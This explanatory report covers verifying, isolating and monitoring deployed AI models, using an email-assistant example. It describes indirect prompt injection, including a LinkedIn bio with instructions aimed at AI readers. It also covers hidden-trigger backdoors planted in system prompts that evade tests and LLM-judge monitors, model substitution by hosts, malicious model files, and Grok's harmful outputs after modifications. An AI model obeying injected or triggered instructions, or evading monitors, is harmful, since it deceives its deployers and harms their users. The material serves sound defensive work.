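# Monitoring deployed AI models, isolating their inputs and verifying their identity

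## What can change between assessment and use

Runtime security for AI models consists of the controls an organisation applies after a model has passed its tests and entered service. Identity verification checks that the running model is the one the testers assessed. Input isolation structures a system so that text from outsiders cannot control what the system does. Monitoring records and examines behaviour during use. An assessment describes a system on one occasion, but people then use that system for months, often on another firm's servers, and it processes text from strangers throughout.

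Suppose a company wants an assistant to read its staff's email, draft replies and book meetings. It picks an open-weight model, one whose trained network anyone can download, then tests and approves it. The company has no suitable hardware, so it pays a hosting firm to run the model.

### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. When an email arrives, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows token by token. Engineers call this process inference. A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it always takes the most likely token, and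 at higher values it sometimes takes others, so the same email can produce different replies.

The model's weights contain nothing about this company or today's email, so for each request, software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the email and perhaps some older correspondence into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens.

The deployed system is the model and everything that runs with it. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts into six kinds. The table applies this list to the email assistant.

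| Component | In the email assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | The approved open-weight model, on the hosting firm's servers | The hosting firm |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) | Rules on tone, and on what the assistant may promise a customer | The company |
| Tools (programs the model can call) | Mailbox search, sending a message, the calendar | The company; outsiders write much of what the tools return |
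| Retrieval (documents that software looks up and adds to the input) | Price lists, earlier email threads | The company chooses the collection; outsiders wrote part of it |
| Software dependencies | The inference engine, and the libraries under the assistant | The hosting firm for the engine, the company for the rest |
| Output processing (code that edits or acts on the finished text) | A step that adds a signature and strips internal links | The company |

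The list is useful but incomplete. Su and colleagues tested a model with seven billion parameters and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of 120 outputs. Adding an instruction through the chat template, the pattern that marks where each speaker's turn begins, changed 77.5% of outputs. Their inventory of components covered neither of these, so a comparison against it found no discrepancy.

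The way people work with a model can matter more than the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but doctor and model assessed each case separately before the model combined their views. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The comparison between the two trials is loose because they were run separately, but it supports the paper's recommendation that evaluators test the whole configuration that people will use.

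### Who controls what

Several parties control these parts. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, assigns control of the model, the serving software and the interface to the provider, which here is the hosting firm. The deployer, here the company, builds a product on top and assembles the text that goes into the model. The company's employees are the users. Resellers sometimes stand between provider and deployer, and a reseller's customer cannot tell which model answers its requests without an extra way to check.

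The European Union's AI Act uses two of these words differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The company with the email assistant could well be both, and a hosting firm that only rents out servers might be neither.

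Outsiders have no account on the system and no contract with anyone, yet they write part of its input. Any text, file, setting or tool result that someone other than the operator can influence is untrusted input. This includes every incoming email, even from a familiar customer, because a thief may be using the customer's account. It also includes the titles of calendar invitations and old email threads that the retrieval step finds months later.

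### A different system from the one tested

A deployed system can come to differ from the assessed one even when no one attacks it. In 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made its coding assistant worse. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26 it shipped an efficiency measure meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models. None of these changes affected the inference layer or the API, the interface through which other firms' programs reach the same models. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first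 reproduce the problems users reported.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI traced this to a change in Grok's prompt that broke the company's internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. That July Grok produced replies with Nazi references, and xAI blamed an update to upstream code, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

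A provider can also serve a different or altered model under the name of the promised one, which is called model substitution. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 that compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) with the weights Meta had published for its Llama models. Answers from 11 of the endpoints followed a measurably different distribution from those of the published weights. Compressing a model to save memory can also shift its answers, so this difference alone does not establish bad faith.

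A deployer that reruns its tests may not catch all of these changes. Su and colleagues altered one component of a system at a time, in ways meant to leave ordinary answers intact, and scored 7,560 examples across the altered and unaltered systems. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered systems, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, accepted 94.1%. The judge's high acceptance rate is partly by design, because its job was to rate quality and most of the answers were good.

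In one variant of the experiment, the system prompt contained an added instruction that took effect only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. The altered system made exactly the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test suite, but on 58 further questions that contained the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

The paper proves that more testing of the same sort would not have helped. Let ε be the average distance between the two systems' output distributions on the test inputs, where 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. A test that draws N samples can beat guesswork by at most Nε. If the alteration never affects the outputs on the test inputs, ε is 0 and the test does no better than guesswork, however many samples it draws. The experiments used models of at most 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the bound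 does not depend on size. It assumes that testers draw their inputs at random from a fixed pool, so someone who guessed the trigger would still find the alteration.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. In May 2026, a software developer tired of automated recruitment messages on LinkedIn demonstrated this harmlessly by adding instructions to a profile page for any AI that read it to say "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* reproduces one result, a job pitch that opens "My Lord Arthur" and continues in Old English. The recruiter's software had fetched the profile for information about a candidate, and the model followed the instructions it contained.

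Researchers call this the indirect form, in which a third party supplies the text and the user has done nothing wrong. In the direct form, the user tries to override the deployer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form early and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat. The email assistant is constantly exposed to it, and because the assistant can send messages, a successful injection could cause it to take an action as well as produce odd text.

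The cause is that single run of tokens. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he accepts that the two attacks look alike but points out that a database can enforce the separation, because the programmer can send data in a form that the database engine will never run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, whatever the source of the earlier ones, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Zhou and colleagues similarly find that nothing in current models enforces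 the boundary between the deployer's words, the user's and a stranger's.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of known injection phrasings and, after checking the matches by hand, confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Many came from site owners trying to protect their content or detect bots, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The study then tested 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

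Those figures probably understate the risk to the email assistant. A search for known phrasings misses new ones, and most of what it found was boilerplate (54 templates account for 95% of cases), whereas an attacker writing to a particular company can tailor the message. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its list of the main risks in language-model applications, for the third edition running. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few incidents have been recorded.

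### Untested conditions and imperfect alarms

Even if the hosting firm serves exactly the approved model and no email contains anything hostile, the assistant can still respond to a vague request by sending a confidential thread to the wrong customer, because no test included a similar request. Tests before release leave such gaps because they take place in controlled settings, outputs vary from run to run and some models can detect an evaluation (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). Failures may occur only under very narrow conditions. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it got past human and automated code review as well as several layers of testing.

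Monitoring is the control for this failure, but a monitor can raise an alarm about something harmless (a false positive) or miss something harmful (a false negative). The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor marks as suspicious, and it determines how much work reviewers have. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 emails a day, ten of them malicious, and a monitor catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 109 emails, a flag rate of 1.1%, and roughly 100 of those are harmless.

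A monitor can also flag many outputs without detecting whether a system has been altered. Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy. It did about as well as random guessing. It flagged 54.0% of outputs from the unaltered system, all false positives, and 52.6% of outputs from the system with an altered prompt, a false negative rate of 47.4%.

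### Why the controls do not replace one another

Identity verification addresses the first failure, in which the running system differs from the assessed one. A match shows that the two are the same but doesn't establish whether either is safe. If the approved model is prone to obey instructions in an email, a verified copy is just as prone. The check can also fail after harmless edits. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing any of the system's decisions, the comparison failed, and a person would have had to investigate.

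Input isolation limits the damage that a stranger's email can do. It offers little protection if the hosting firm swaps the model or an employee rewrites the system prompt, because those changes arrive through trusted channels. It also doesn't help when the model responds harmfully to a user's legitimate request.

Monitoring covers the widest range of changes, since it can in principle detect the effects of a swapped model, an injected instruction or an untested situation. But it can detect these effects only once they have begun, and it misses some of them. If an altered system behaves normally until a trigger appears, a monitor has nothing to flag before then. A comparison of components can expose the alteration before the first email arrives, if it covers the altered part.

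For the email assistant, that comparison has to come first, because the company chose its safeguards and set its alarm thresholds for the system it tested, and a different model may not behave the same way under them. To make the comparison, the company needs a manifest from the day of approval that lists every component with its hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

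## Recording and signing the system that was assessed

The email assistant's manifest has to cover a folder of model files, a system prompt, tool definitions and software versions. The company also needs to detect edits to the manifest itself, which a digital signature makes possible.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash function computes a fixed-length value, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, the function that most of the tools below use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest edit gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so two firms can check that they hold the same 140-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters. A mismatch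 does not indicate whether one weight has changed or the entire model is different.

Computing a hash requires reading every byte of the file, which takes time when the file is large. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time this adds for servers that download a model before they start answering requests. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass after the download added as much as 53%.

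A large model usually comes as many files, including pieces of the weights, a tokenizer and configuration. A manifest lists each file's path and hash, so signing the manifest fixes the combination of files. If a publisher signed each file separately instead, users would have many signatures to check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that someone could also mix files from different releases, each with a valid signature, into a model that nobody ever tested. A manifest also lets users check only the files they need, and a program can hash many files at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests hashing extremely large files in portions. A further hash, the root hash, can then stand for the whole model in other documents.

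A manifest alone offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can replace a model file, compute the new hash and edit the manifest to match. A digital signature makes such edits detectable. The signer holds two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. A program computes the signature from the private key and the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an edited manifest.

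### How OpenSSF model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works for any type and size of model. The process has five steps.

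1. **Hash the files.** The signing tool reads every file in the model's folder and computes its hash. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software library that implements the format, the tool by default skips files belonging to git, a system for tracking versions.
2. **Build the manifest.** The tool lists each path with its hash and writes the list in a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
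3. **Sign the manifest.** The signer can use a private key, a certificate from the company's own system, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The tool stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model files untouched.
4. **Log the signature.** With Sigstore, the tool also enters the signature in a public log. Signers who use their own keys skip this step.
5. **Verify.** The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the manifest.

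Red Hat demonstrated the process on a small language model from IBM. The signed copy passed verification. After someone deleted a single configuration file, verification failed, although the weights had not changed.

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered version. Users should verify the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

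Publishers have been quicker to sign models than users have been to check the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's account. Authors have no extra work to do, but the signature doesn't cover anything that happened before the upload. Kliukovkin found that users still had to check signatures manually during download, and that KServe, a widely used system for running models, would load whatever weights the storage address returned. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check, which the KServe community was still reviewing in July 2026.

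### What Fulcio and Rekor add

With traditional signing, a thief who copies the private key can sign anything until someone notices, and users need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which publisher. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Overview* explains the two services that make this possible, a certificate authority named Fulcio and a public log named Rekor.

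To sign a release, an engineer at the firm that developed the email assistant's model logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Fulcio with proof of the login. Fulcio checks the proof and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key, so a thief can't steal it later. The company needs to know only which account should have signed the model.

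The certificate expires soon after it is issued, so a company that verifies the model a year later needs evidence that the engineer signed while the certificate was still valid. Rekor provides that evidence by storing the manifest's hash, the signature and the certificate with a signed timestamp, in a log where entries can be added but not changed.

If an insider signs an unauthorised model under the developer's identity, the log also records that signature, so the developer can find it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives rogue insiders as a reason for logging every signature.

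This second benefit depends on somebody reading the log. Fulcio accepts a valid login as proof of identity, so a thief who takes over the engineer's account receives a genuine certificate. Fulcio publishes all its certificates in a separate log, but Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching for certificates they did not request. It also says that misbehaviour by either service could go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs. Sigstore recommends a second login factor for every signing account but cannot check that signers use one.

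The company can sign its own manifest for the email assistant with the same tools. A public log entry would reveal the manifest's hash and the signer's identity but not the system prompt. If the company wants to keep the hash and identity private too, it can run its own copy of Sigstore or sign with an ordinary key.

### Valid signatures on harmful models

A valid signature shows who signed a set of files and that the files have not changed since. Sigstore's *Threat Model* warns that "not everything that's signed is secure" and leaves each user to decide which identities to trust for which software. When Google announced the first stable version of the signing library, it likewise made its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure. If an attacker alters a model before the developer signs it, the signature will be valid for the altered model.

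CoSAI's paper allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. The signature proves who made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the signer's honesty and the quality of the test.

Some file formats for models can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, so a model can be dangerous before it produces any output. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a controlled environment and records what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, the largest of the three. They class two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these two gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine and was downloaded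 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it.

Four existing scanners, which inspect files without running them, caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. That comparison favours ModelShield, since it covers only models that ModelShield had found. In a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected every model those scanners flagged. Eight proved malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them, so the count of 41 is probably too low. By August 19, ModelShield had found another 105 malicious models in a further scan of about 224,000 models on Hugging Face.

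Anyone who uploaded one of these models could have signed it, and the signature would have passed verification. The email assistant's company can avoid this danger by choosing a format such as SafeTensors, which stores only weights and is designed to prevent code from running. The weights can still encode harmful behaviour, which neither a signature nor a scan for malicious code would reveal.

### Compressed copies of a signed model

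A signature also covers only the files in its manifest, and people often run a different file. Engineers quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16), so that they fit on cheaper hardware. The quantized file has a new hash, and a third party often produced it.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the original. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights in that format. No publisher of the other 198 recorded enough detail for someone else to repeat the compression and get an identical file. The main obstacle is that rounding differs slightly depending on the computer and software used, which can change the stored numbers. GGUF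 has no field for recording that environment.

Some of these copies can be reproduced if enough details are known. Liu and Tsai took four of the repositories whose publishers had disclosed most of the inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details alone. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network. With these, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. One non-default choice of the compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

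Liu and Tsai point out that the third party's signature on the compressed file would prove who published it but not that it came faithfully from the signed original, because a dishonest publisher could also sign an altered copy. If the hosting firm plans to run a compressed copy of the email assistant's model, the company has to test that copy and record its hash, because the developer's signature on the original does not cover it.

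### Manifest comparison against output checks

A signed manifest is useful only if comparing hashes catches changes that ordinary testing would miss. Su and colleagues tested this with DIB-Bench, the source of the 7,560 examples described in the previous section. They gave 120 tasks to an unaltered system and to six altered versions, each with one component changed. The tasks included making policy decisions, choosing the right tool and refusing to reveal a secret. They ran the experiment with three pairs of models and three random seeds.

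The outputs of each version were scored, and the hashes of its six components were separately compared with those in the manifest. The table gives the percentage of versions that each method accepted. The strict rules add tighter requirements, for example on the format of an answer.

| System | Standard rules | Strict rules | GPT-5-nano as judge | Manifest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
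| Different model | 95.2 | 72.4 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Altered tools | 92.7 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Altered retrieval | 89.0 | 67.0 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Altered software dependencies | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Altered output processing | 61.9 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 0 |
| Average of the six altered systems | 88.6 | 73.1 | 94.1 | 0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. GPT-5-nano was more lenient with every system, including the unaltered one. Its acceptance rates for unaltered and altered outputs differed by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the standard rules. The strict rules produced the largest difference, 12.3 points, but rejected about one in seven outputs from the unaltered system.

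The same trade-off appears when a tester has to pass or fail a whole system. If the tester requires 90% of outputs to be acceptable, four of the six altered systems pass under the standard rules. Under the strict rules, all six fail, but so does the unaltered system.

Output checks worked when a task happened to use the altered part. The change to output processing passed the standard rules on none of the tasks about secrets and on 44% of the policy tasks, but the rules accepted nearly everything on most other tasks. Substituting a much smaller model was also fairly easy to detect, because the strict rules accepted only 38.3% of its outputs. When the replacement was about as capable as the original, the rules did not detect the swap. In one pair the replacement scored higher than the promised model (100% against 92.8%), so a company that reran its tests after the swap would have seen an improvement.

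Most of these tasks were synthetic, but the pattern held on two public benchmarks. On a benchmark that tests calls to software functions, the unaltered system passed every task and the altered systems passed 99.9%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the unaltered system passed 27.7% and the altered systems passed 27.6%.

Manifest comparison got a perfect score on an easy test. Every alteration changed a component listed in the manifest, and a changed component almost inevitably has a different hash. The result confirms that the method works as designed and that it locates the fault, since only the altered component mismatched in each case. It does not show how well the method would work against someone who alters a part the manifest leaves out.

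### How much testing can detect

The bound in the previous section limits the detection advantage of N random prompts to at most Nε, where ε is the average shift in the system's outputs. The advantage is the probability that the test flags the altered system minus the probability that it flags the unaltered one. The bound holds because each independent prompt and its answer can add at most ε to the advantage.

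If ε = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the advantage is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A test that wrongly flags an unaltered system 5% of the time would then flag the altered one at most 15% of the time.

An alteration that completely changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000 and leaves the rest alone would have this value of ε. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include at least one affected prompt is about 9.5%, just under the bound, so the company's test would probably miss the alteration. If the assistant handles 10,000 emails a day, the alteration would still affect customers about once a day.

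At 10,000 prompts the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits how well a test can do, but a test of this size may still fail. A tester who could recognise an altered answer on sight would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. For the general case, Su and colleagues prove that (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) samples are enough to keep the probability of error below δ. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 5%, that is about 740 million samples. This guarantee holds only if the tester knows which feature of the answers to count.

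The main advantage of manifest comparison over testing is that it needs no prompts and its result does not depend on ε. This matters most for changes that rarely affect an answer. In the earlier experiment with a hidden trigger, comparing hashes immediately revealed that the system prompt had changed. The 81% rate of harmful outputs in that experiment was for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The rate was 48% for a Llama model with 8 billion and 100% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. Su and colleagues infer that more capable models carry out hidden instructions more reliably, but three models are weak evidence for a trend.

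### Two limits of manifest comparison

The comparison covers only what the manifest lists, so it did not detect the changes to the temperature and chat template described in the previous section. Su and colleagues found the same with other models, where unlisted changes altered between 15.8% and 100% of outputs. They then combined an unlisted component with a hidden trigger. On ordinary tasks the altered system made the same decisions as the original, and every hash in the manifest matched, so neither testing nor manifest comparison revealed the change. On prompts containing the trigger, 86.2% of outputs were harmful.

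The second limit is false alarms. A minor update to a software library raised one, as did the harmless rewording of the system prompt, because a hash does not show whether a change is a corrected typo or a malicious instruction. A company that patches its software every week would need a review every week, and reviewers who see many harmless mismatches may start to approve them without looking closely.

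A longer manifest leaves fewer places to hide a change, but routine edits will trigger alarms more often.

### The email assistant's manifest

Su and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include a short descriptor of the system tested, with an entry for each of the six components. The table shows their descriptor filled in for the email assistant.

| Component | What the descriptor records | Entry for the email assistant | Who supplies the current value |
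|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Revision identifier; hashes of the tokenizer and chat template | The approved release of the open-weight model, with its tokenizer and template | The hosting firm |
| Prompt | Hash of the complete system prompt | The rules on tone and on promises to customers | The company |
| Tools | Hash of the tool definitions and of the code that chooses between tools | Mailbox search, sending a message, the calendar | The company |
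| Retrieval | Hash of the retrieval rules; identifier of a snapshot of the documents | The search settings, price lists and earlier email threads | The company |
| Software | Versions of dependencies; hash of the packaged software | The inference engine and the libraries under the assistant | The hosting firm for the engine, the company for the rest |
| Output processing | Hash of the code that edits the finished text | The step that adds a signature and strips internal links | The company |

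The descriptor also records how the company obtained each value. The weakest evidence is a party's own statement. Stronger evidence includes a signed record of how the software was built and attestation, in which hardware typically signs a statement of what a machine has loaded.

Including the chat template closes the gap that the hidden trigger exploited. But the published descriptor has no entry for temperature, so the hosting firm could change that setting without causing a mismatch unless the packaged software includes it. The same is true of other defaults, such as how much a model reasons before it answers.

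If the developer signed the release, the company can add the root hash from the developer's manifest to the model entry. The hash ties the entry to the actual files, while a revision identifier only labels the release. CoSAI's paper suggests using the root hash for this kind of cross-reference.

Retrieval is the hardest entry to keep current. The assistant searches earlier email threads, and every new email changes that collection, so a snapshot from the day of approval is out of date within minutes. Mismatches are therefore normal, and the company learns little from them. It can still detect a change to the search settings, which have their own hash, but the manifest offers almost no protection against a malicious email added later.

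The company can compute the hashes for the prompt, the tools and the output processing on its own machines, but it depends on the hosting firm for the hashes of the model and the inference engine. If the firm had swapped the model, it could send back the hashes recorded at approval, and every entry would still match. Su and colleagues did not test against forged manifests, and they note that software alone cannot rule out forgery.

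## Proving which model is running on a server

The email assistant's manifest records the hash of the approved model, and the hosting firm may well hold that file. Neither fact shows that the firm's servers loaded the file or that the model wrote a particular reply. The firm could load a cheaper model to save money, or send some requests to a smaller one when its servers are busy. A routing service between the company and the firm could make the same swap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this risk as one reason for wanting proof. The company can ask for evidence before the model loads, while the machine is running, or about an individual reply.

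### Checks at loading

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that starts and manages programs across a group of servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for it, the model validation operator, which verifies a model's signature before a program uses the model. An administrator writes a configuration entry that gives the locations of the model and its signature and the identity that should have signed the model, then labels each program that needs the check. When Kubernetes is about to start a labelled program, the add-on inserts a verification step that runs first. The program starts only if the model's files match the signed manifest.

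Sigstore describes the add-on as alpha software. It checks only models on storage attached to the server, and it ignores any program that had no label when it started. It also runs the check only once per start, so it won't detect later changes to the file until the next start.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader gate at the same point. It would examine signed claims about how developers made the model, such as the training data and code, along with the model's file format and security scan results. It would then admit the model, block it or hold it for review. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate holds the model and records what the team must supply, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works, and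 they accept that it could miss a hidden trigger in the weights.

Both tools protect a hosting firm from bad files. They give the firm's customers very little protection, because the firm runs the check and could switch it off and still report that the model had passed.

### How attestation works

Attestation moves the check into hardware that the firm does not control. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that outside software, including the administrator's tools, cannot read or change the data inside. Recent processors can isolate an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so ordinary software runs in it without changes. Nvidia's H100 and some later chips extend this protection to the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic.

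*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with Intel's version, TDX. For the email assistant, the steps would be as follows.

1. The firm starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a hash of its software. This hash is called a measurement. The software inside then hashes the model as it loads.
2. The company sends a random number, which prevents the firm from answering with an old report.
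3. The processor puts the measurements and the random number into a report, and an Intel component signs it with a key that other software on the machine cannot read. The GPU supplies its own signed statement for inclusion.
4. The company checks the signatures and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects. Intel and Nvidia supply the values for their own components, and the company's manifest supplies the hash of the model.
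5. If everything matches, the company sends a decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine. The key might unlock the company's stored correspondence. A developer with secret weights could encrypt them and release the key in the same way.

The last step enforces the comparison, because a machine with the wrong software never receives the key and so cannot read the data.

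Attestation stops the firm from sending back the hashes recorded at approval, which it could still do with the manifest. But the processor measures only the software image, and that software hashes the model. Someone the company trusts therefore has to examine the image, and again after each update, to confirm that the software hashes the model it actually uses.

### What attestation costs

PAL\*M is a prototype that runs on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. To attest a reply, it hashes the model, tokenizer, question and reply, and includes all four hashes in the signed report. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed it on a single prompt and a session of 50 prompts.

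| Model | One prompt, without and with PAL\*M | 50 prompts, without and with PAL\*M | Extra time for 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s, 43.3 s | 227.0 s, 256.2 s | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s, 40.6 s | 471.2 s, 489.7 s | 4% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s, 29.9 s | 232.7 s, 249.4 s | 7% |

Most of the extra time went on hashing. With the Llama model, hashing took 27 seconds for the single prompt and 28 seconds for all 50, while producing the signed reports took less than a second in each case. The extra time per reply therefore falls as the session gets longer.

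Attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign each reply reduces the overhead further. *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, a set of slides by Duddu, a member of the same team, gives an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17% for this method, compared with 39% to 3,955% for attesting every reply from scratch.

These figures leave out the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the baseline machine also ran under TDX. They also come from small models on one GPU, and a large commercial service could behave differently. But the hardware is already on sale, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both support protected GPUs.

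PAL\*M can also attest work done before deployment. Liu and Tsai found that outsiders could not confirm that a compressed model came from the signed original. With PAL\*M, the publisher can compress the model inside a protected machine, which hashes both versions and signs the result. This took 813 seconds for the Llama model, compared with 774 without attestation. A tester can attest a benchmark score in a similar way. Readers then do not have to rely on the tester's honesty, but they still have to judge the benchmark's quality.

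### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

Chantasantitam and colleagues used a tool for analysing security protocols to prove that someone who controls the host's software cannot forge or replay a PAL\*M report. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, and it excludes physical attacks.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents such an attack on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Two earlier attacks worked only on the older DDR4. SecurityWeek reports that the newer attack affects the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD. It also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those machines.

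Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice. Nvidia also puts advanced physical attacks out of scope, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

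The exclusion matters here because the hosting firm, whose honesty the company wants to check, has physical access to the machines. Attestation is still good evidence against mistakes and remote intruders. It is weaker against a firm willing to tamper with its own servers, though a firm that swaps models to save a few cents has little reason to go that far. A government might have more reason, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates none of twenty controls on running models as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model.

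### Why honest machines disagree

The most direct way to check a reply is to run the claimed model on the same input and compare the outputs. But two runs often produce different text even when the server is using the claimed model and the temperature is zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition, as can the type of GPU and the software version.

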